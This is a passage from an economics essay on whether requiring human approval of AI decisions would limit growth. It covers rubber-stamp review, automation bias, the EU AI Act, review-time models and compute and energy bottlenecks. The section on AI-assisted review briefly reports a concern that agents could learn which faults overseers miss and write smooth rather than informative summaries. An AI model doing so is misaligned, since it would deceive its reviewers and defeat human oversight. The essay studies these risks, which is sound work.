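*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, sets out three scenarios instead of one forecast. Each scenario specifies the three inputs above and the shares of AI's use that replace workers and assist them. The model also includes unemployment, investment and research.

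| Estimate | Gain from AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% | Ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel (median) | About 7% | Ten years |
| Anthropic, modest change | 1.6% | By 2030 |
| Anthropic, substantial change | 8.3% | By 2030 |
| Anthropic, extreme change | 32% | By 2030 |

The first two rows refer to productivity and the others to GDP. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations of AI, and the median answers came close to the substantial-change scenario.

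Faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical tasks. The extreme scenario's growth therefore comes almost entirely from AI doing existing work more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues think the research estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

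A small estimate does not show that growth has a ceiling. The three-number formula omits σ because substitution hardly matters when costs change only a little. In the worked example, the exact gain is 0.76 percent if σ is zero, which implies a ceiling, and 0.88 percent if σ is 2, which implies none. A trial measuring a 15 percent saving would therefore give nearly the same forecast for both economies. Acemoglu's low figure is compatible with an economy that could later grow without limit, while Anthropic's extreme scenario, which sets σ at 0.5, describes a fast-growing economy in which every task is essential.

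### How a trial could test the ceiling

A direct test would give every team the same agents and vary only the approval rule. Researchers could randomly assign teams to approve every action, approve plans or see only exceptions, and then compare how much finished work of equal quality each team produced. If approval were essential and already scarce, adding more agents would not raise the output of teams that approved every action, while the other teams' output would keep rising. The Alibaba and interview trials each used a single approval rule and compared AI with people doing the work themselves, so they do not show how much the rule reduced output.

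The test would also have to last long enough for people to change how they work. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by only about 12 percent when they first used AI, and took about nine months of use to double. Alibaba's trial lasted 17 days. Jobs, products and procedures change little in a short trial. Over a few years, a firm under an approval requirement could train more reviewers or redesign its products to need fewer decisions, so the requirement may reduce output more in a short trial than it eventually would.

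Even a well-designed trial would measure approval capacity at only one moment. To find out how fast it grows, researchers would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of tools and hold reviewers to the same standard every time. METR's survey is a crude substitute for this. Its median respondent said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If approval capacity grew at anything like that pace, the third premise would be wrong for the near future. But the survey recorded people's impressions of all their work. The code reviewers He and colleagues studied are closer to the people an approval requirement would depend on, and their output of detailed reviews barely rose per person.

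## Careful review and rubber-stamp approval

The software company that doubled its output with AI handled the extra code partly by letting people read less of it. Requiring human approval would not necessarily prevent this. A firm could have people sign every decision but examine hardly any. This would raise the limit on output, because a signature takes a second and a proper review may take an hour. The first premise of the growth argument, that approval stays human, therefore has to mean more than a human signature on each decision.

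### Four conditions for a meaningful review

Suppose a doctor must approve every dose change that an AI proposes in a drug trial. For her approval to be meaningful, she needs evidence she can use, such as the patient's blood results and the reason for the change, rather than a bare recommendation or a thousand pages of raw data. She also needs time to weigh the evidence and the authority to refuse without missing a quota or annoying her employer. Her refusal must also change what happens to the patient, which it doesn't if the software offers the rejected dose to other doctors until one accepts it.

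Approval that fails any of these conditions is rubber-stamp approval, however well it meets the others. For example, a doctor who approves a treatment without the blood results is rubber-stamping it even with all afternoon to decide, as is a doctor who has the results but only two seconds to read them.

Approval rates alone barely distinguish careful review from rubber-stamping. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of all proposals, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100 percent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest a better test in which known errors are planted among the proposals and the firm counts how many the reviewer catches.

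### Insurance claims denied in about a second

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. A program called PXDX had flagged these claims because the patient's illness was not on Cigna's approved list for the test or treatment. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The program was a simple matching rule that Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier, so rubber-stamping does not require advanced AI.

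Completing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. That would require more than 140 doctors working 40 hours a week for the two months.

Cigna did not hire more doctors to review claims carefully because of the cost. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills than to review them. In 2014 the company estimated that adding a nerve test to its denial list would let it reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so these denials saved money only because the doctors barely reviewed them.

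Few of the mistakes would have been discovered, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal, a doctor himself, got an outside reviewer to rule that his $350 blood test had been necessary, seven months after he took it.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that PXDX was designed to speed up the approval of covered claims, and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before signing a denial. The judge dismissed one of the patients' three claims and let parts of the other two proceed. The case is far from a verdict, and in August 2026 the two sides proposed a timetable for arguing until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue as a group, according to the *Joint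 Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

If the reporting is right, a firm can formally comply with an approval rule for years while its reviewers decide almost nothing. The case concerns small bills at one company, and patients bore most of the cost of mistakes. Firms would probably review decisions more carefully if they had to pay for the mistakes themselves.

### Why reviewers miss errors

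More time and better evidence would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to accept what a machine suggests. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems the machine has not flagged. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about an automated task when other work competes for their attention. Someone who directs several AI agents at once works under those conditions constantly.

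Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. The policies may even do harm, because an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm in the belief that its staff will catch the errors, and then blame the staff when they don't.

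Green would instead require each agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. This would take little extra reviewer time as the number of decisions grew. But people would be approving the system rather than its individual decisions, so this arrangement would not meet the strict definition of tool AI.

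The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95 percent of the systems tested, AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, much as in a tool AI economy. The table shows the accuracy one research team found using the same set-up for two different tasks.

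| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person advised by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI advice helped people in both tasks. But with the hotel reviews, letting a person make the final decision raised the error rate from 27 percent for the AI alone to 31 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

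On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than AI, but fell short of AI by 0.54 when AI was better.

Generative AI has not changed this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where AI was also tested alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

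These results imply that as AI overtakes people at more kinds of decision, a human veto in a tool AI economy could make the average decision worse as well as slower. Calculations based on reviewers' time leave out this drop in quality.

A human veto that slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if it stops one catastrophe. People who want to keep AI as a tool mostly fear rare disasters and systems that pursue the wrong goals, but the experiments measure average accuracy on tasks with known answers. They therefore do not show whether a reviewer would stop a catastrophe, and the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to assume she would.

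### Reviewing the work of agents

AI agents make reviewing harder because a reviewer has to follow a long series of actions rather than judge a single answer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than people can absorb them, and that constant requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect a similar problem when agents interact with one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, they warn that human oversight could become saturated before anyone can intervene.

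Catalini and colleagues argued that reviewers may also lose their skill as AI takes over the routine work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because it leaves operators least prepared when the system fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents to win users' approval could make this worse. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write smooth summaries instead of informative ones.

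The argument is plausible, but it relies heavily on evidence from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. It does not establish how much skill people who review agents lose, or how quickly they lose it.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the AI's, take regular breaks and keep practising the work without AI. Employers could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and could bar anyone who profits from an approval from reviewing it. Several of these remedies take up reviewers' time, which is scarce when decisions require their approval. If reviewers spent one day a week practising without AI, approval capacity would fall by a fifth unless the practice made them faster.

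### What European law will require

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, education, border control and the courts, and AI in some regulated products. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page as of July 27, 2026. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

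These provisions cover three of the four conditions for a meaningful review: evidence, authority and an effect on the outcome. They set no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases one person may handle.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law.

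Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act requires developers to build in oversight measures or specify them for their customers, but does not clearly oblige the customers to carry them out. They also doubt that a stop button is much use against an agent whose actions nobody can reverse. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias.

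None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market when the rules take effect generally does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. The European Commission may also relax the requirements for products that other safety laws cover equally well.

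Article 14 is therefore much closer to exception handling than to an approval requirement. A company could comply while AI decided nearly every case, so the article would barely limit growth. A rule meant to guarantee meaningful review would also have to settle how long a review should take.

### How long a review should take

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose that each approved decision is worth 1, and that errors in an unreviewed decision cause an expected loss of 2. If a reviewer spends x units of time on a decision, a share e^(−x) of the errors escapes her. Longer reviews therefore catch more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last. The net value of each unit of her time is

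(1 − 2e^(−x)) / x

The last column of the table doubles the expected loss to 4.

| Time per review (x) | Errors missed | Decisions per unit of time | Net value, loss of 2 | Net value, loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2.0 | −0.43 | −2.85 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 1.0 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| 1.7 | 18% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 2.7 | 7% | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 4.0 | 2% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

With a loss of 2, reviews shorter than about 0.7 units have negative net value, because the losses from missed errors exceed the value of the decisions. Net value peaks at about 0.37 when reviews last about 1.7 units. In longer reviews, the reviewer finds few further errors while other decisions wait.

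If the expected loss doubles, the best review time rises to about 2.7 units and the peak falls to about 0.27. Reviewers then approve over a third fewer decisions. Approval capacity can therefore shrink when AI starts to take riskier actions, even if the number and skill of reviewers stay the same. If the decisions also become twice as valuable, the best review time stays at 1.7 and the net value doubles.

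Better AI has the opposite effect because it makes fewer errors. If the expected loss falls to 1.2, the best review takes only about 0.7 units and the peak rises to 0.58. Once the loss falls below 1, the average decision is worth taking without review, so the best amount of review in the model is zero. The case for human approval would then depend on dangers that an average loss understates, such as a small chance of an irreversible disaster.

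In the model, another proposal is always waiting, as it would be if human approval were the binding constraint. If proposals were scarce, reviewers should spend longer on each one, because doing so would not delay others.

In this model, rubber-stamping raises measured output by giving up the control that justified the rule. A reviewer who spends 0.5 units of time on each decision approves 3.4 times as many as one who spends 1.7, and production rises accordingly. But each unit of the faster reviewer's time destroys 0.43 of value. Some of that loss may appear in output statistics only years later, and some may never appear.

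Forecasts for a tool AI economy need to account for how carefully humans review decisions. If approvals take seconds, the economy might produce almost as much as one with autonomous agents, but it would be hardly any safer. Reviews careful enough to provide the safety would let far fewer decisions through, so it would be a mistake for a forecast to assume the output of rubber-stamp approval and the safety of careful review.

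Firms would often have good reason to choose rubber-stamp approval. If a firm pays for only a quarter of the damage, an expected loss of 2 costs it 0.5, and it does best by signing as fast as it can. With these numbers, so does any firm that bears less than half of the losses. A law that required only a signature would leave this incentive in place. To change it, a government could make firms pay for more of the harm, or send inspectors to plant errors and fine the firms that miss too many.

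### Reviewing with AI's help

In principle, AI could make review both faster and more accurate by checking facts, finding similar past cases and pointing out the weakest part of a proposal. If such a tool lets a reviewer find errors twice as fast, the peak net value of her time in the model doubles to about 0.75. She then spends half as long on each decision and still misses just under a fifth of the errors. If she prefers accuracy and keeps spending 1.7 units on each decision, she misses only 3 percent of the errors, and the net value of her time still rises from 0.37 to 0.55.

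In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI improved people's performance more when it explained its output, and also when people and AI handled different parts of a task. But these are correlations across very different experiments, and the 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from either.

The 2026 analysis is itself an example of AI-assisted review. AI agents searched 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the results. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different model family checked a larger sample. This saved a lot of reading, but even if all 30 papers in a sample had been free of mistakes, the true error rate could still have been nearly 10 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own checks as a sanity check and warn that models from different families may make similar errors.

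Shared errors could cancel most of the assistant's benefit. Suppose the assistant doubles the reviewer's speed but cannot detect a fifth of the errors, because it misses the same things as the AI that made the proposals. If she relies on it completely, she can achieve a net value of at most about 0.39, barely more than the 0.37 she managed alone. If the assistant cannot detect half of the errors, no amount of review time makes the decisions worth approving.

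This calculation treats the shared errors as accidental. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about agents that learn which faults their overseers are unlikely to notice. Errors that escape review might then include the deliberate ones that human approval was meant to stop.

Reviewers can guard against rubber-stamping by doing part of each review independently. For example, a doctor could read the blood results and choose a dose before opening the AI's recommendation. If her own check always takes five minutes, she can approve at most 12 decisions an hour, however good the AI becomes. Without that check, she could approve as many as the AI could process, but AI would in effect be authorising the decisions of other AI, which the first premise rules out.

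## Whether experiments, capital or energy would limit growth first

A doctor who spends five minutes checking each dose can approve at most 12 an hour. That limit lowers output only if more than 12 doses an hour need her approval. The fourth premise of the growth argument is that decisions across the economy would pile up in this way before laboratories, machinery or electricity ran short.

Human approval can be required for every experiment without being the binding constraint, which is whatever currently limits output. Suppose a company's laboratories can run 100 experiments a year and its reviewers can approve 400. Hiring more reviewers would not increase the number of experiments, but adding a second set of laboratories would double it.

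### Too few reviewers, or too long a wait

Human approval can hold back output in two ways. Proposals can arrive faster than people can review them, so the backlog grows and some work never happens. Even when people can review every proposal, work stops while it waits for a decision.

Suppose a project needs ten years of experiments and then one year of approvals. Removing the approvals would shorten it from eleven years to ten. If AI cut the experiments to one year and approvals still took a year, removing the approvals would halve the project's length.

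The effect on output depends on whether projects build on one another. If a firm starts ten unrelated projects every year, ten finish every year whether each takes ten years or eleven. Ending approval brings them all forward by a year but does not change the pace. If each project instead builds on the last one and improves the product by 30 percent, a delay lowers the growth rate:

| Experiments | Approval | Yearly improvement with approval | Yearly improvement without approval |
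|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 year | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 14% | 30% |

A one-year wait for human review slows growth far more when the other steps are fast. It doesn't slow growth, though, if reviewers can do their work while the experiments are still running.

Delays also appear before reviewers run out of time, because proposals arrive unevenly. In a standard model of a queue with one reviewer, the average wait is the length of a review multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes half an hour, the average wait is half an hour when the reviewer is busy 50 percent of the time, four and a half hours at 90 percent and nearly 50 hours at 99 percent. Quick decisions therefore require reviewers with time to spare.

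### Clinical trials

The drug rentosertib has a history much like the eleven-year project. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify the protein that the drug blocks, at the end of 2019, and to design the molecule. On September 9, 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's timetable for the rest:

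| Stage | Expected end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Finishing 52 weeks of treatment and analysing the results | December 2029 | 13 |
| Preparing the application | March 2030 | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | September 2030 | 6 |

The regulator's review takes six of these 48 months, and about 5 percent of the nearly 11 years since Insilico found the protein. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said its fastest projects had gone from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months. After that, he said, they move at the same pace as other companies' projects.

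An instant decision at the end would shorten the timetable by an eighth. That figure overstates the delay a tool AI rule would cause, because human regulators already do this review and might well keep doing it in an economy with autonomous agents. The timetable omits the smaller approvals within the trial, which could add some delay.

AI might shorten the other stages. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each will enrol roughly one patient every four months. If AI helped find all the patients within six months, the timetable would fall to 28 months, and the regulator's share would rise from 13 to 21 percent. The year of treatment is harder to shorten, because doctors need to see how the patients' lungs change. A simulation might one day predict this from early measurements, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against ordinary trials, which take years. Finding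 patients and waiting for results are therefore likely to remain the main limits on new medicines for at least the next few years.

### Computing power for AI research

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips rather than patients. If more thinking cannot make up for a lack of experiments, a shortage of chips would hold back autonomous agents as well as people.

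Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got the two contradictory results mentioned earlier. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They estimated how far the companies had shifted from staff to chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The shift was large, which implies an elasticity of 2.58.

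But the leading models were also growing, so a realistic experiment needed more chips each year. Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at that scale instead of raw computing power, and found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

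The data are weak for both estimates, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote a year later, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. The two sources may define research differently, but their ratios of research to training differ by a factor of 27. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if it were equally wrong every year, but nobody has shown that it is.

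If the low estimate is right, requiring people to approve experiments would add little to the cost of AI research while chips are scarce. Large experiments are few and expensive, so people could review each one. Ten hours of review at $100 an hour adds only 0.1 percent to the cost of a $1 million experiment.

Better methods could loosen this constraint. If researchers could predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at such predictions, which may be too pessimistic. But AI systems that do research also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli's model of AI research, described earlier,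 leaves out experiments, so its simulations probably overstate how easily that research could speed itself up.

Research limited by its supply of chips could still grow extremely quickly if manufacturers kept expanding that supply at the current pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year.

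### The cost of building quickly

An economy can usually build machines faster by paying more for each one. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, includes these adjustment costs. For ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, the formula is

total cost = I + aI²/(2K)

where I is the capital added in a year at its normal price, K is the existing stock, and a is set at one year. Adding 10 percent to the stock costs 5 percent more than the normal price, and doubling the stock in a year costs 50 percent more.

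The cost of computing rises much more steeply, because chipmaking relies on specialised equipment and a new chip plant takes about two years to build. With GATE's default settings, adding 10 percent to the stock of computing costs 1.3 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price.

In the earlier example of an economy where machines do all the work, people invested 40 percent of output and the economy grew by 30 percent a year. GATE's adjustment costs for ordinary capital would reduce that growth to about 24 percent, and its adjustment costs for computing would reduce it to about 12 percent. To keep growing at 30 percent with the computing costs, the economy would have to invest more than its entire output.

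Adjustment costs therefore greatly slow growth but do not cap it. They depend on how fast the capital stock grows relative to its size, so a large economy can expand by 12 percent as easily as a small one. Approval capacity can cap growth if the number of reviews stays fixed while the economy grows.

Despite these costs, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027 in GATE's default run, a figure that astonished the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. American growth was still close to its usual range in July 2026, so the forecast looks far too high. One reason may be that a single planner makes GATE's investment decisions and, by default, knows exactly how AI will progress.

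The default costs for computing, by contrast, look too steep. At the recent pace of growth, and with 30 percent of chips wearing out each year, the formula implies that new computing costs about 20 times its normal price, but in Whitfill and Wu's data, computing became much cheaper over the decade to 2024. Manufacturers may have expanded so quickly by switching factories from other chips to AI chips, which they can't do indefinitely.

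Both economies would face these costs. A chip plant costs billions of dollars, so a tool AI economy could easily afford to have people review its major decisions. The delay from these reviews would matter more than the capacity to do them. If approvals added three months to a two-year construction project, the plant would take an eighth longer to start production.

### Energy and places to use it

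The physical limits on energy for computing are far above today's use, but growth at the recent pace would reach them in about a decade. GATE includes a pessimistic estimate of how efficient today's type of chip could ever become. If chips that efficient used as much energy as the whole world uses now, they could perform about 8 × 10^34 operations a year, roughly 270,000 times the capacity of all the AI chips in 2025. At 3.3-fold growth a year, computing would need all that energy after about ten and a half years. Growth would have to slow before then unless people produced much more energy or invented a more efficient type of chip.

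Local opposition already constrains data centre construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report in *The Economist* that local pushback led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years.

Human approval is the binding constraint on these projects, but a tool AI rule did not create it. Neighbours and local officials could delay data centres just as long in an economy with autonomous agents, unless governments took away their power to do so.

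Requiring people to approve a data centre's uses might not delay its opening. Suppose a new centre waits four years for a grid connection, and people need three months to decide which AI systems it may run. They can decide during those four years, so removing the approval step would not make the centre open any sooner.

### Physical work

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, but do well at logic and mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this to Restrepo's model of growth with AGI. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as an hour of cognitive work. Computing in the example grows by 22 percent a year, so machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years.

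These dates are unreliable, partly because Bara treats an estimate of the world's computing power per second as the total for a year, which makes the starting amount about 30 million times too small. The gap of about 80 years between the two dates is more informative because it does not depend on the starting amount. Computing has to grow ten-million-fold to close the gap, which would take only 13 or 14 years at the recent pace of 3.3-fold a year. But the ten-million figure is a rough assumption, and robots need bodies as well as computing.

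An approval requirement lowers the output ceiling relatively little as long as people do the physical work. Suppose that physical work makes up half of all tasks, σ is 0.3 and everyone moves to the tasks that remain human. By the ceiling formula, output can then reach 2.7 times that of an economy without automation. If the law reserves another 5 percent of tasks for human approval, the ceiling falls by 13 percent, to 2.35 times. Once robots can do all the physical work, the approval requirement is the only limit left in the model, and the ceiling rises to 72 times. Without the requirement, there would be no ceiling.

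Robots would have to be very reliable to reach that point. If a robot packed one car part a minute and succeeded 96 percent of the time, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and a person might have to sort out each failure. Even with better software, factories would still have to build millions of robots.

The strictness of the rule would matter especially for robots. If a person had to approve each movement, she would in effect be operating the robot by remote control, and automation would save little labour. If she could approve a day's plan for a whole warehouse, robots would probably remain the scarce input.

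### How long the other limits would last

Even if the fourth premise is false today, it might become true later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that rapid advances in technology would lead to an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth. Autonomous AI might design and run chip plants, build robots that make more robots, and replace some experiments with simulations. Human approval could then become the main limit on growth in a tool AI economy.

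This prediction depends on how well thinking can make up for a lack of equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a research formula with an elasticity of one and weights of 0.7 on thinking and 0.3 on physical inputs. A thousand times as much thinking in the same laboratories would then produce about 126 times as much effective research. With Benjamin Jones's elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, even unlimited thinking would produce only 3.3 times as much. In that case, a shortage of laboratories would limit research almost immediately, and freeing AI from human approval would do little until someone built more of them.

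Tool AI could help loosen these limits too. Engineers with excellent tools could design better plants, robots and simulations, and no one would need to approve the designs until it was time to act on them. Autonomous agents would have the greatest advantage where expansion takes a huge number of separate decisions, such as how to repair millions of robots that each break down in a different way.

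For the company with spare reviewers, the limit on growth could change abruptly. Its laboratories start with 100 experiments a year, and its reviewers can approve 400. If laboratory capacity grows by 20 percent a year and approval capacity by 1 percent, the reviewers become the limit after about eight years. Until then, abolishing approval would not add any experiments. Afterwards, growth in the number of experiments drops from 20 percent a year to 1 percent. If the reviewers could approve 40,000 experiments at the start, the change would come after about 35 years. Researchers who studied only the company's first few years would find that approval did not slow growth, and would miss the later slowdown.

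The date would differ widely between sectors. The table gives a rough judgement for a rule that requires approval of every consequential decision.

| Sector | Likely first limit today | What could make approval the first limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software and online services | Reviewers, or customers' attention | Little needs to change |
| Lending and hiring | Reviewers | Little needs to change |
| New medicines | Patients and treatment time | Simulations that can replace most of a trial |
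| AI research | Probably chips | Useful results from much smaller experiments |
| Chip plants and data centres | Construction, power and local consent | Much faster building and easier permits |
| Manufacturing and care work | Capable robots | Cheap robots that still need frequent decisions |

Human approval would first limit growth mostly in sectors where AI can already do much of the work on a computer. Software accounts for only about 2 percent of American GDP, so even a severe shortage of software reviewers would at first reduce total output only slightly. The loss would become large once cheap robots and faster construction let the physical sectors grow at a similar pace, because people would then have to approve decisions across most of the economy.

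## Estimates of the output forgone

A shortage of approvals across most of the economy could greatly reduce output, but few economists have tried to estimate by how much. The most direct attempt is the RAND study by Sytsma, which starts Tool World and Agent World from the same point in 2025 and compares their output in 2045. In a typical simulation, Agent World's output ends up about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. The study's best-known figure, about 3.6 times, is an average raised by a few extreme simulations.

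### The two economies in equations

In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

where K is the capital stock, H is the number of human workers, A is the level of technology and α is 0.35. AI does not appear in this equation. It helps only researchers, who then improve technology faster. In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

If there were as many agents (N) as human workers, and each agent could do the work of five people (ω = 5), the economy would have six times as much labour. With the same capital and technology, it would produce 3.2 times as much output.

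The number of agents is the stock of computing multiplied by χ (chi), the number of agents each unit of computing can run. People invest a fixed share of output in computing, and its price falls by 15 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much by 2045. After a "takeoff" between 2026 and 2030, χ rises as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma calls this self-replication, although the equations only link χ to the price of computing. With that link at its strongest setting, each unit of computing also runs 26 times as many agents by 2045.

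People do all the research in Tool World, with tools multiplying their output. In Agent World, agents can do research by themselves. Sytsma ran both economies 1,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random from ranges that include these:

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| Boost from tools to a human researcher's output | 10 to 90 percent |
| Human workers that one agent replaces in production | 1 to 10 |
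| Human researchers that one agent replaces | 1 to 20 |
| Share of GDP invested in computing | 0.3 to 10 percent |
| Agents that one unit of computing can run | 0.00001 to 0.01 |

A unit of computing here is 10^15 operations a second for one day. An agent needs 100 units at the most favourable value. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second would use about 87 units in a working year, so the best agents in the simulations are roughly as efficient as the brain on that estimate. The worst need 1,000 times as much computing. Sytsma labels most of the ranges for agents highly speculative.

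### An average that depends on extreme runs

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth, 2025 to 2045 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Sytsma gives the ratio between Agent World and Tool World as 3.55, 3.6, "three times" and "nearly four times" in different places. Compounding the growth rates in the table produces none of these figures. Over 20 years, the mean rates of 5.8 and 2.0 percent produce a ratio of about 2.1, and the median rates about 1.65.

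The differences arise because compounding magnifies fast growth. Suppose output grows at 2 percent a year in one simulation and 10 percent in another. After 20 years, output is 1.5 times its starting level in the first and 6.7 times in the second, an average of 4.1. An economy growing at their average rate of 6 percent would reach 3.2 times its starting level.

Sytsma reports that some runs leave Agent World several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. Among 1,000 runs, a single run in which Agent World is 1,000 times larger adds 1 to the average ratio, so two or three such runs could account for most of the reported gap. Tool World grows slightly faster in about 2 percent of runs, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce. It may also grow faster in those runs because the equation for research in Agent World gives human researchers no help from tools.

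The median is a better guide than the mean to how much output a tool-only rule would probably forgo by 2045, though the mean is reasonable for someone who wants to count a small chance of enormous wealth in full. Both depend on the ranges, and the results depend most on χ, which nobody has measured for agents that can replace a worker.

Sytsma also finds that Agent World grows only a little faster than Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but more than 30 percentage points faster by 2045 when they make up at least 90 percent. He suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But in most runs with few agents, the agents are expensive or work poorly, so these runs do not show how much an economy with cheap, capable agents would lose by letting them do only half of its research.

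### Assumptions that widen or narrow the gap

Tool World grows slowly because AI can't do the work. The model has no reviewers, queue of proposals or essential task. Sytsma's estimate therefore measures the value of a second workforce that can multiply, not the cost of requiring people to approve its work.

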